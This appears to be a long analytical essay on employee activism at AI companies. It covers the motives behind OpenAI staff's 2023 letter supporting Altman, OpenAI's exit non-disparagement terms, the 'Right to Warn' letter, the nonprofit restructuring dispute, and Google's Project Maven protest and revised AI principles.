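The people who quit immediately are stronger evidence. Brockman, Pachocki and a third senior researcher, Szymon Sidor, left before anyone had written a staff letter or announced jobs at Microsoft, so they gave up their positions without knowing what they would do next. But all of them were senior enough to find work easily, and Brockman had just lost his seat on the board.

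Support for Altman also appeared before there was a letter to sign. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, wrote of a "night of a hundred hearts" on Saturday, when most employees, including Murati, publicly backed Altman and Brockman. This was more than a day before Microsoft's offer, which suggests that the letter's organisers drew on existing support. But posting a heart on social media takes little effort, colleagues notice who has posted one, and the tender offer was already in doubt by then.

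One employee in the Business Insider report said Altman was "not the best CEO" but "millions and millions of dollars and equity" were at stake, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). This is the most direct evidence that anybody signed for money, but it too comes from one person, who is unnamed. Together, this employee's and Voss's accounts show that the staff included both kinds of people, but not how many there were of each.

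Belief in the mission is harder to assess, because "the mission" could mean two things. The signers wrote that the way the board had acted had "jeopardized all of this work" (quoted in Tech.co's *Microsoft Hires Sam Altman, OpenAI Workers Threaten to Follow*). If the mission was for this team to build advanced AI well, the dismissal did threaten it. But the mission also included a legal safeguard, the nonprofit's control over what the team built. The signers threatened to move the whole project to Microsoft, where no nonprofit would control it. People who valued the safeguard highly would be unlikely to make that threat, so most signers probably cared more about the team and its work than about who governed it.

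One good reply is that a safety researcher who valued the nonprofit could have signed, and even moved to Microsoft, out of concern for the mission, although she would have preferred that nobody leave. She might have concluded on Monday that everyone else was leaving and that her work would be useless if she stayed, because safety research is most needed wherever people are building the most capable models.

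Anger at the board was probably the most widespread motive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Leopold Aschenbrenner*) that by Monday morning he thought the board should probably resign because it had lost too much credibility with employees. But he refused to sign, objecting that the letter didn't call for an independent board. (The signers did ask for two new "lead independent directors", so presumably he wanted something stronger.) If even someone who refused to sign thought the directors should go, many signers must have thought so too, and a good number of them may have had no strong view of Altman.

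But an explanation from the board wouldn't necessarily have ended the revolt, since Murati and Sutskever already knew its reasons and signed anyway.

### Pressure from colleagues, and fear

Aschenbrenner says he did not sign "despite pressure to do so". He is the only non-signer in the accounts considered here to have described this pressure publicly under his own name. Sohail, again summarising Business Insider, writes that "some employees" felt pressured to sign. Farrow and Marantz report that colleagues sent imploring messages to people who hesitated, and called them. These accounts, together with the earlier reports that staff pressed Sutskever to change sides, make it nearly certain that there was some pressure. Nobody has shown how many of the 747 signers felt it, or how many would have refused without it.

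A pleading phone call could also be sincere. A researcher who believed her company would collapse within days would call her friends and beg them to sign. They might then sign because she had persuaded them, because they didn't want to let her down, or because they noticed she was keeping track of who signed.

Fear could have led employees to sign even if nobody had called them. The signers put their names to the letter, so anyone with a staff directory could identify the 23 who hadn't signed. Suppose an employee has no opinion about Altman. If he returns and she hasn't signed, she is one of the very few people who didn't help him. If the board wins and she has signed, she is one of 747, and the directors can't punish 747 people out of 770 and still have a company. Signing is safer in both cases, even if she privately thinks the board was right.

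Aschenbrenner's later experience suggests that staff may have had reason to fear not signing, because someone at OpenAI remembered who hadn't. He says that before the company fired him in 2024, a lawyer asked him whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing during the board events. He also named Andrej Karpathy and Jan Leike as the two most senior people he believed hadn't signed. Both had left by the time he spoke.

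This is weak evidence of retaliation. OpenAI told employees that it had fired Aschenbrenner for leaking, which he disputes. He gives more weight to a memo he had shared with board members about the company's poor security. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* also treats the memo as the main issue. He mentions his refusal to sign only as one of several ways he had "ruffled some feathers". Zvi cautioned in *OpenAI #8* that this is one side of the story, although OpenAI hadn't answered it more than a week later. The departures of Karpathy and Leike also prove little, because plenty of signers have left OpenAI too, including Sutskever and Murati.

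Nothing that happened in 2024 could have caused anyone to sign in November 2023. Staff's decisions depended on whether they expected non-signers to suffer, and any such expectation could have been wrong.

### How one hesitant person can stop a letter

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of how crowds come to act together. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will. Someone with a threshold of 50 waits for 50 others, while someone with a threshold of 0 will act before anyone else has.

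In this model, a company might have 770 employees whose thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 769. The employee with threshold 0 signs the letter first. The employee with threshold 1 sees that name and adds hers, which makes enough signatures for the employee with threshold 2. This continues until the last employee sees 769 signatures and signs. The entire staff has then signed, although only one of them would have done so unprompted.

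If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and everyone else's stays the same, only the first employee signs, because everybody else is waiting for at least two names. The average threshold in both companies is 384.5, to one decimal place, and a survey of employees' attitudes would hardly distinguish them. Yet an outsider would conclude that the staff of one company was in revolt and that the other had one unhappy employee.

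The model can reproduce OpenAI's actual total of 747 signatures. If 23 employees have thresholds so high that they never sign, and the others have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 746, the letter gets 747 names. The total is the same if those 747 employees all have a threshold of 0 because they badly want Altman back. The count is therefore compatible with one committed supporter or with 747, so the 97% signing rate doesn't show how many employees privately agreed with the letter.

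Even a list of everyone's thresholds wouldn't show who agreed with the letter, because people can have the same threshold for different reasons. An employee might wait for 300 names because she is shy, or because she wants to be sure the threat will work before she risks her visa, or because she disagrees with the letter and will sign only when abstaining becomes dangerous.

How fast people signed is a little more informative. The first 500 or so had signed by about breakfast time in San Francisco, so they must have signed overnight or soon after waking. If each had been waiting for exactly one more colleague, the list would probably have grown more slowly, so many of the first 500 likely had low thresholds. The model fits the later signers better.

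A real workforce also differs from the model in ways that make organisers important. In Granovetter's example every signature counts equally, but at OpenAI the names of Murati and Sutskever must have influenced people far more than a new recruit's did. An organiser who rings an undecided colleague in effect lowers that colleague's threshold. She needs to persuade only enough of the 770 people to keep others signing at the points where they would otherwise stop.

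### Whether the threat to leave was a bluff

According to DailyAI, one former OpenAI employee told Business Insider, "It was sort of a bluff that ultimately worked." This person was still in touch with people who worked at the company. People often repeat the quotation as though the staff had admitted it together. DailyAI's headline attributes the confession of a bargaining tactic to "employees", and Sohail attributes the claim to several current and former employees in one place and to a single former employee in another.

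It is also unclear what staff were bluffing about. They probably didn't want to work for Microsoft. A current employee called it the biggest and slowest of the major technology companies, and another said that they had all left big corporations "to move fast and build exciting things". Microsoft had promised to match their pay, but only verbally, and one employee doubted that it would compensate them for the equity they would give up. Microsoft's own staff were reportedly furious about the promise because the company had laid off more than 10,000 people that year.

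But the same report suggests that many would have left anyway. According to insiders cited by DailyAI, employees were prepared to act on the threat, but really meant to look for jobs at other AI start-ups. Other jobs would have been easy to find. Salesforce offered researchers equity as well as pay, and its chief executive extended the offer to employees in the US on work visas whose immigration status was at risk, according to another Fortune report (2023). It hardly mattered to the directors whether the researchers all moved to Microsoft or scattered across other companies, because OpenAI would have lost them either way.

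"Bluff" may also be the wrong word because even an employee who hoped never to work at Microsoft might still have left if she expected her colleagues to go. Suppose that the engineer whose equity is worth $3.2 million at the tender price would have $1.6 million under Shear if most staff stayed, and that a job at Microsoft would bring her $1 million in new equity. (The last two figures are invented.) She does better by staying if she expects her colleagues to stay, but by leaving if she expects them to go, because her stake in OpenAI would soon be worth nothing.

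Staff can carry out a threat to quit together even if none of them is keen to leave. Each signer could honestly have told the directors in private that she didn't want to go, and the company might still have been empty by Friday. Staff themselves didn't know what they would do, because it depended on what they expected of one another. The letter changed those expectations by showing each employee that 746 others were at least considering leaving.

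### A revolt without equity: Market Basket

A dispute at Market Basket, a supermarket chain in New England owned by the Demoulas family, helps test whether equity explains the revolt at OpenAI. In June 2014 the chain's board dismissed its president, Arthur T. Demoulas. His cousin and rival, Arthur S. Demoulas, led the side of the family that controlled the board. The chain's roughly 25,000 workers had no union and owned no shares, so if equity explains why staff fight for a dismissed chief executive, we would not expect them to fight for him.

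In July warehouse staff and drivers stopped deliveries. The shelves emptied, thousands of people attended rallies, and many customers shopped elsewhere in sympathy. The company fired eight managers who had helped organise the protest. The protest lasted about six weeks, until Arthur T. agreed to buy out his cousin's side of the family for more than $1.5 billion and returned to run the business.

Equity is therefore not necessary for a revolt of this kind. OpenAI's signers threatened to give up their jobs but in the end lost nothing. At the Market Basket supermarkets, some staff lost their jobs and many part-timers lost hours of paid work, so their revolt would be hard to dismiss as a bluff.

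But Market Basket's workers also had money at stake. Under Arthur T., the company paid bonuses and contributed generously to a profit-sharing plan for their retirement, and many feared that his cousin's side would sell the chain or drain its cash. They owned no shares, but they considered Market Basket an unusually good employer and associated that with Arthur T. Workers can therefore show such loyalty without equity, though self-interest may still explain it.

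Arthur T. lost his job a second time in 2025, but this time there was no comparable revolt, and the stores stayed open and fully stocked. The board, backed by his three sisters, suspended him in May along with two of his children and several other executives. It accused him of planning a work stoppage and dismissed him in September.

Arthur T. was the same leader at the same company, and many of the workers who had fought for him were still there. But this time the board removed likely organisers early, and in July it dismissed two managers whom the company had also fired during the 2014 protest. In Granovetter's terms, it removed people with low thresholds before others could follow them. The directors also left the chain's long-serving finance chief in charge, whereas in 2014 they had brought in two outsiders, and they told workers that their bonuses and profit-sharing were safe. Affection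 for Arthur T. evidently wasn't enough by itself, but with only two episodes to compare, we can't tell which of these differences mattered most.

OpenAI's directors did almost the reverse in 2023. They left Altman's allies in charge of the company, gave staff no assurance about the tender offer, and then brought in an outsider. If they had secured the share sale first and explained their decision to employees on the Friday afternoon, they might have faced a much smaller revolt, even if staff had liked Altman just as much. It is unclear whether they could have secured the sale in secret, since they would have had to negotiate it with Thrive.

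### What could separate the motives

Neither money nor devotion to Altman explains every employee's decision. Aschenbrenner didn't sign, even though he stood to receive equity worth close to $1 million. The employee who thought Altman wasn't the best chief executive can't have acted out of devotion to him.

It is much harder to say how much each motive contributed. The final count doesn't help, because nearly everyone signed. Suppose we split OpenAI's 770 employees into two equal halves by the value of their equity. If all 23 non-signers were in the half with less equity, 94% of that half would have signed, compared with 100% of the other. That gap of six percentage points is the largest possible, and it would be compatible with money having mattered a great deal or hardly at all.

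We could learn more about why employees signed by comparing the order of their signatures with the equity each held, but no such comparison is public. Whoever kept the letter presumably still has a record of the order, and OpenAI knows how much equity each person had at the time. If those with the most equity had signed first, money would look more important.

Even then, the effects of equity and trust in leadership would be hard to separate, because staff who stay longer build up more equity and get to know the people in charge better. Voss had come to trust Altman and Brockman over four years, during which she had presumably also accumulated equity.

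## Former OpenAI staff and the company's rules, 2024 to 2025

Some of Voss's early colleagues did not come to trust OpenAI's leaders as she did. In late 2020 and early 2021, a group left the company and founded Anthropic. It included Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, his sister Daniela, and Jack Clark.

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that he and his colleagues left OpenAI because of Microsoft's investment or because they disliked selling AI products, as outsiders often assume. He said the disagreement was about how to do such things well, and that he would rather pursue his own vision with people he trusted than keep arguing with somebody else's.

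Leaving to start a company requires little sacrifice if investors are keen to fund it, and Anthropic has made its founders extremely rich, so their departure from OpenAI is poor evidence that staff will make sacrifices for a principle. It also removed some of the people most likely to stand up to OpenAI's leaders. Amodei's notes on Altman's conduct agreed with Sutskever's, but Amodei had been gone for almost three years when the board fired Altman in November 2023. If he and his co-founders had still held senior positions at OpenAI then, the board might have had allies among the staff, and undecided employees might have heard from somebody other than Altman's friends.

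### The resignations of May 2024

Sutskever announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI. Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with him, also quit, at first saying only "I resigned". On 17 May he explained why, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities and had reached a breaking point (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

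Part of the quarrel was over a public promise of computing power. When OpenAI set up the superalignment team in 2023, it said it would commit 20% of its computing power to the work over four years, according to NBC Los Angeles. The forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* quotes a TechCrunch report in which someone on the team said that the company often denied its requests for computing power and that this kept the team from doing its work. If that is right, OpenAI's leaders failed to keep a public safety commitment, and only the team's researchers were in a position to notice.

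The team had very little leverage. It had about 20 members, by the estimate in *OpenAI Exodus*, another forum post, while the company had 770 employees in November 2023. If all of them had left together, OpenAI would have lost about one employee in forty, and none of the people who built and sold its products. The company dissolved the team within days of its leaders' departure and moved some of its members elsewhere. Altman said he was sad to see Leike go and that there was more work to do.

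Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, had quit in April. He said he had joined hoping that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, but had gradually lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle AGI.

Sutskever's farewell was much warmer. He said he was sure the company would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", even though he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of dishonesty and later testified that he had never changed his mind. Farewell messages are evidently a bad guide to what people think of their former employer.

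### What a departing employee had to sign

On the day Leike gave his account, Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, revealed why former staff could not speak freely. She had seen the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. It included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and prohibited signers from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity.

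On 22 May Vox published a second article, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, that shows how the procedure worked for employees. Suppose an engineer with $3 million of vested equity resigns on 1 March. Her hiring paperwork said she would have to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. This probably didn't worry her, because a general release is usually just a promise by two parties not to sue each other. The release OpenAI now sends her includes the lifelong non-disparagement agreement.

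The 60 days would give her until 30 April to find a lawyer and decide. But in two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, which would give her only until 8 March. OpenAI resisted requests for more time. When one person asked for two more weeks, a representative replied that refusing to sign "could impact your equity".

If she signs, OpenAI only lets her keep the $3 million in equity she already has, which she would otherwise lose under the company's documents.

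A departing engineer with $3 million in vested equity might hire a lawyer and refuse to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. When one former employee did this, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his equity and instead told him that he would be ineligible for future tender offers unless he signed. In his position, the engineer would still own $3 million on paper, but she could sell it only at a tender offer, so she might never receive the money. OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's vested equity.

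The incorporation documents of the company that held staff equity allowed OpenAI, at its "sole and absolute discretion", to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. An employee dismissed for refusing an order would ordinarily lose only her unvested equity, but at OpenAI she could in theory have lost all her vested equity too.

Most former employees signed non-disparagement agreements, so we can't infer much about whether they were content from how little they criticized OpenAI before May 2024.

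Kokotajlo refused to sign, believing he was giving up equity that *OpenAI Exodus* puts at 85% of his family's net worth. This is the clearest case at OpenAI of someone accepting a large personal loss to stay free to criticise its leaders. He presumably kept the equity, since the company later said it had cancelled nobody's, but he couldn't have known that when he decided. Leike also took a risk, because he published his criticisms before OpenAI withdrew the terms.

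### Who knew about the terms

Altman apologised on Saturday 18 May. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and said of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

The documents that Vox obtained carried these executives' signatures.

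| Document | What it did | Who signed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separation letter | Made vested equity conditional on signing a release within 60 days | Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice-president of people |
| Non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreement | Barred criticism in return for vested equity | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
| Incorporation documents of the equity company, April 2023 | Let OpenAI cancel vested equity or block its sale | Sam Altman |

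Altman might have signed the documents without knowing about the clauses, since chief executives sign many long documents and don't necessarily read them all. It is harder to believe that nobody in the leadership knew. Kwon's letter stated the threat to equity plainly, and that same spring, company representatives were emailing departing staff to warn them about it. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge, and received an apology from Kwon that didn't answer the question.

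### How OpenAI came to drop them

OpenAI backed down in six days. At first it promised only not to cancel anyone's equity. On Wednesday 22 May, Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at the weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The same day, the company told employees it was removing the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. On Thursday it wrote to former employees to release them from their existing non-disparagement promises, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

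Staff were angry. Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that employees had been raising concerns all week and that some "bristled" at the link between equity and silence. These reports rely on a few unnamed sources, and nobody has published how many employees complained or what they threatened to do.

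The effect of the staff's anger is hard to separate from that of the publicity. An employment lawyer had told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual", so OpenAI also had legal reasons to retreat. Kwon said his team had already been working on a fix. But the company had kept these terms for five years, and its representatives were still pressing people to sign that spring, so it is difficult to believe it would have released everyone that week if Piper hadn't published. Most current staff seem to have learned of the terms from her article. Her reporting probably mattered more than their anger, because several hundred employees became furious after reading what was in their own contracts.

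Staff prevailed against their leaders here, but this is limited evidence that they acted on principle, because every current employee would leave one day and stood to lose their vested equity. In opposing Altman, staff were defending their equity, as they had been six months earlier, in November 2023, when they supported him against the board. Many must also have objected to the gag itself, but nobody had to choose between that principle and their equity.

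OpenAI told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price and that it didn't expect this to change, but it did not immediately promise to stop excluding them from tender offers. By the end of the year, some former employees could sell shares to SoftBank alongside current staff, at the same $210 a share (Goldman, 2024).

### The right to warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released former employees from non-disparagement agreements, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

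| Employer | Current, named | Current, anonymous | Former, named | Former, anonymous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had earlier worked at Anthropic, was the only signatory to criticise the industry under his own name while still working at one of these companies. The four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Seven months earlier, 747 of their colleagues had put their names to a letter supporting Altman. The difference must partly reflect opinion, but it also reflects the risk of signing, and we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed.

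The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have little obligation to share it. They said that until governments supervise these companies properly, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protection doesn't help much because it covers illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them came from legal conduct.

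The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" made four demands of AI companies. William Saunders, one of the former OpenAI employees who signed it, illustrated each demand with examples, most of them hypothetical, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*.

1. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. Saunders cited OpenAI's exit agreements as the example to avoid, and complained that it still hadn't settled the question of tender offers.
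2. Staff should have an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. A telephone line to a single director who can tell who is calling would fail this test, because that director could bury an embarrassing report.
3. Staff should be free to discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets. Saunders imagined a company that invites its employees to write openly about safety but quietly reprimands those who write anything negative.
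4. Companies should not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed. In his example an employee reports a concern, waits 30 days without an answer and then talks to a reporter, revealing as little as possible.

The signers also wrote that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to overcome the companies' financial incentives. OpenAI's nonprofit board had been the best-known example. These staff thought the leadership needed restraining, but after November 2023 they wanted people outside the company to have the information and did not ask for a stronger board.

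*What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published in Casey Newton's newsletter Platformer, was unimpressed by how little the signers disclosed. It noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint to the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The complaint looks stronger now, because it probably concerned the release in India that Farrow and Marantz later described. But readers in June 2024 could not check it. The signers said confidentiality agreements kept them from saying more, but people with nothing to reveal could have said the same.

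### How companies and lawmakers responded

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline for staff. The company had opened the hotline in April 2024, before the letter, according to OpenAI (2026). Its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and may pass some to the board's audit committee. This falls well short of the second demand, because an employee worried about the company's leaders would be reporting to departments that work for them.

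In July, OpenAI whistleblowers disclosed that they had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, alleging that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities. On 1 August Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Altman about the complaint to ask how often employees had requested permission to approach federal authorities and whether the regulator was investigating. His staff had already requested records twice in July without getting them, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Five other senators had written a few days before to ask how OpenAI would keep its safety promises.

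Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan also wrote to Altman, saying that the signers of the open letter had announced a loss of confidence in OpenAI's behaviour. The letter contains no such statement. The signers requested better reporting procedures, and Warren and Trahan mistakenly attributed Kokotajlo's reason for resigning to the whole group.

These letters produced replies and some changes to company documents, but no new legal duty. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected reports to any government agency, and it later published the policy. It was the only major lab to have done so at the time of a later campaign by supporters of whistleblowers, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*. One company, which The Information doesn't name, sent the campaigners a legal demand to stop. Anthropic has since changed its policy too. The Information also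 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets.

OpenAI met the first demand for most of its former staff, but met the second only in part. The company said in 2026 that it forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns through its internal channels and recognises their right to go to government agencies. It didn't mention a right to go public when those channels fail, which was the point of the fourth demand.

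### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI's leaders proposed to remove the rule that had allowed the board to dismiss Altman. OpenAI (2024) announced that its directors were considering turning the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would become richer but would no longer control the company. The purpose was to raise more capital and lift the nonprofit parent's restrictions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines new for-profit structure in bid to stay ahead* (2024). Not For Private Gain describes the proposed nonprofit as an entirely separate charity, with no explicit connection to AI safety.

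In November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to take the company's work to Microsoft, out of the nonprofit's reach. The December 2024 plan would have had a similar effect through a legal restructuring, without staff having to leave the company.

Former staff objected at once to OpenAI's pivot to a "public benefit" model. Miles Brundage, who had led the company's work on AI policy, saw "red flags". He worried that with a well-funded charity on the side, OpenAI's leaders would feel free to run the business as a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He thought the original mission had to govern product decisions, such as pricing and safety measures. A charity that only funds good causes would not control whether the company sells a dangerous model.

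On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, represented by Harvard professor Lawrence Lessig, asked the court hearing Musk's lawsuit for permission to file a brief. Most of them had worked on safety or policy, and four (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright) had also signed the "right to warn" letter. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that they accused the company of betraying the mission that had drawn them to it.

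They based their case on OpenAI's charter, a public statement of principles. In the charter, the company promised to use AGI for everyone's benefit, avoid uses that harm humanity or concentrate power, put safety research first and avoid a dangerous race. One of the twelve, Todor Markov, argued in a sworn declaration that the charter was a "smoke screen" that attracted and kept idealistic employees "while providing no real check" on the company's growth.

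If Markov is right, a formal rule can make staff less likely to restrain their leaders. For example, a researcher who worries about a race to AGI might join OpenAI because its charter forbids one. Whenever she has doubts, she reminds herself of the charter and keeps working. Without it, she might have stayed away or asked harder questions. But the charter doesn't restrain the leadership, because only the board could enforce it, and the board depends on the chief executive for information.

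Markov's evidence that this was deliberate is weaker. He said that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew about the exit agreements, and was therefore probably lying about his commitment to the charter too. The second charge doesn't follow even if the first is true, because Altman might have believed in the charter when OpenAI published it and changed his mind once he needed tens of billions of dollars. But the researcher's position would be much the same either way, since the charter could not hold the company to its promises after its leaders stopped believing in them.

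OpenAI didn't comment directly on what Markov said about Altman. It said that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that the mission would stay the same. The twelve were worried that the nonprofit would lose control of the company, which could happen even if the nonprofit continued to exist.

Markov told Fortune that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. That makes his testimony more credible, but he had moved to Anthropic, which would benefit from anything that held OpenAI back. The brief had eleven other names on it, and Goldman doesn't report what equity they held.

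Later that month, nine former OpenAI employees joined more than 30 signers of an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Goldman (2025) reported that the signers asked the two officials to intervene before the company could buy out the nonprofit's control.

### Who changed the plan

OpenAI changed its plan on 5 May 2025. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit would control it and hold a large share (OpenAI, 2025). Altman told employees in a letter that the decision had come "after hearing from civic leaders" and after discussions with the two attorneys general (Fortune, 2025). Taylor, the chair of the board, gave the same account.

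The announcement came 24 days after the twelve former employees went to court and 12 days after news of the open letter. The attorneys general had far more power than the former employees did, so the timing alone doesn't show that the former employees had won. OpenAI's nonprofit was a Delaware charity based in California, and both states make their attorney general responsible for protecting charitable assets. Either official could have gone to court to stop the conversion. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, told the court in Musk's case in December 2024 that she was reviewing the plan, more than three months before the former employees filed anything.

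Former staff could only try to persuade the people who had that power. Their efforts may have helped, since they could explain from experience how the company had used its charter to recruit them. Officials also probably found it easier to take a hard line when former insiders were asking for one. The former staff may also be among the "civic leaders" whom Altman and Taylor mentioned. No public evidence shows that either attorney general decided anything because of them.

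The effect of Musk's lawsuit is also uncertain. Altman and Taylor didn't mention it, but they were unlikely to credit a man they were fighting in court. In the spring of 2025 the suit threatened the conversion, because a judge might later have undone it. It also gave the twelve former employees a case in which to file their brief. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026, months after the new structure took effect, so a win in court can't have brought that structure about. The attorneys general were probably decisive, while the lawsuit and the former employees made it harder for OpenAI to resist them.

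OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, with the OpenAI Foundation in control of OpenAI Group. The Foundation held about 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at that month's $500 billion valuation, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how much of that belonged to employees.

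Former staff and their allies saved the nonprofit's formal control, which OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have ended. The practical effect of that control depends on the directors, most of whom sit on both boards, and on whether officials keep watching. One of those officials, Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings, said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", according to Not For Private Gain.

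Current staff stood to gain from the change through their equity, which gave them a reason to like both the original plan and the final one. OpenAI had been a "capped-profit" company, which limited how much its investors could earn, and the new structure replaced that arrangement with ordinary shares.

### What current staff did and thought

There is very little evidence of what OpenAI's current employees thought of the conversion. None of them seems to have organised a public letter on either side. Altman explained the change of plan to them in writing, but their response isn't public.

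Employees who stayed silent may still have opposed the plan. An employee who opposed it in early 2025 had most of her wealth in a company whose leaders decided who could sell shares and when. She would have known from the exit agreements that the same leaders had recently been willing to threaten people's equity. She may also have thought the attorneys general would deal with the plan, or found the legal details too obscure to fight over. Several of the colleagues who might have organised a protest with her had already left and were signing court filings.

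There are a few signs of what staff thought about other matters. Newton wrote in June 2024 that most employees "seem content" and that jobs at OpenAI were still in great demand, though this was only a well-informed journalist's impression. In the same period, employees objected to the timetable for releasing GPT-4o, a new version of the model behind ChatGPT. One OpenAI representative admitted that the company had "squeezed" the safety testing into a week. Press Herald reported that the leadership kept to its schedule, though a spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners. Staff had raised their objections internally, and outsiders learned of them only because some of those employees talked to the Washington Post.

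In October 2025, shortly before the restructuring closed, one senior employee publicly objected to OpenAI's legal demands for documents from small nonprofits that had criticised it. Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that this didn't seem great and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

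## Staff protests over military contracts at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Achiam criticised his employer alone, but in 2018 thousands of Google employees together protested against a contract with the US Department of Defense, and they succeeded. Google's leaders later deleted the rule that the protest had produced. In 2026 Google's staff protested against another Pentagon contract, so far without success.

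### Project Maven

Google supplied some of the AI that the Pentagon's Project Maven used to interpret drone video. The system could also have helped the military aim drone strikes, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. Google described its part as "non-offensive", and Diane Greene, head of its cloud business, defended the contract at a company-wide meeting.

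Staff wrote in an open letter that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked the company to cancel the contract, and to "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build technology for war. More than 4,000 had signed by early April, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). A company spokesman replied that most of them had signed before Google had a chance to explain the work. But the protest didn't end once it had explained. By mid-May around a dozen employees had resigned, according to Silicon Republic's *Google staff resign in protest of continuing military collaboration* (2018). (Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of "dozens", which is probably too high.)

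In early June Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract. A few days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then had about 85,000 employees, so a dozen departures can't have hurt it much. Its leaders were more likely worried about further departures, recruitment and publicity. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, so the programme continued without Google, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

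In the principles, Google promised not to build weapons, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. These limits were much narrower than the ban staff had asked for. Since Google had called its work on Maven non-offensive, its leaders could have argued that the new rule didn't prohibit it.

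Staff had also asked Google to enforce its policy. The principles gave nobody outside the leadership the power to enforce them, and in the same post Google promised "a willingness to adapt our approach".

### How Google dropped the pledge

In February 2025 James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis announced revised principles in Google's *Responsible AI*. They argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that there was a global competition to lead in it, and that democracies should lead. They wrote that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They didn't mention that Google had removed its list of applications it would not pursue. Bloomberg confirmed the removal from screenshots of the old page, in a report The Boston Globe ran as *Google nixes language on weapons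 in AI principles*.

Under the new principles, Google weighs each project's benefits against its risks and promises to respect international law and human rights. Before the change, an engineer asked to work on software for choosing targets could have pointed to the list and said that Google had ruled this out. Now she would have to argue that the risks outweighed the benefits, and her managers would decide.

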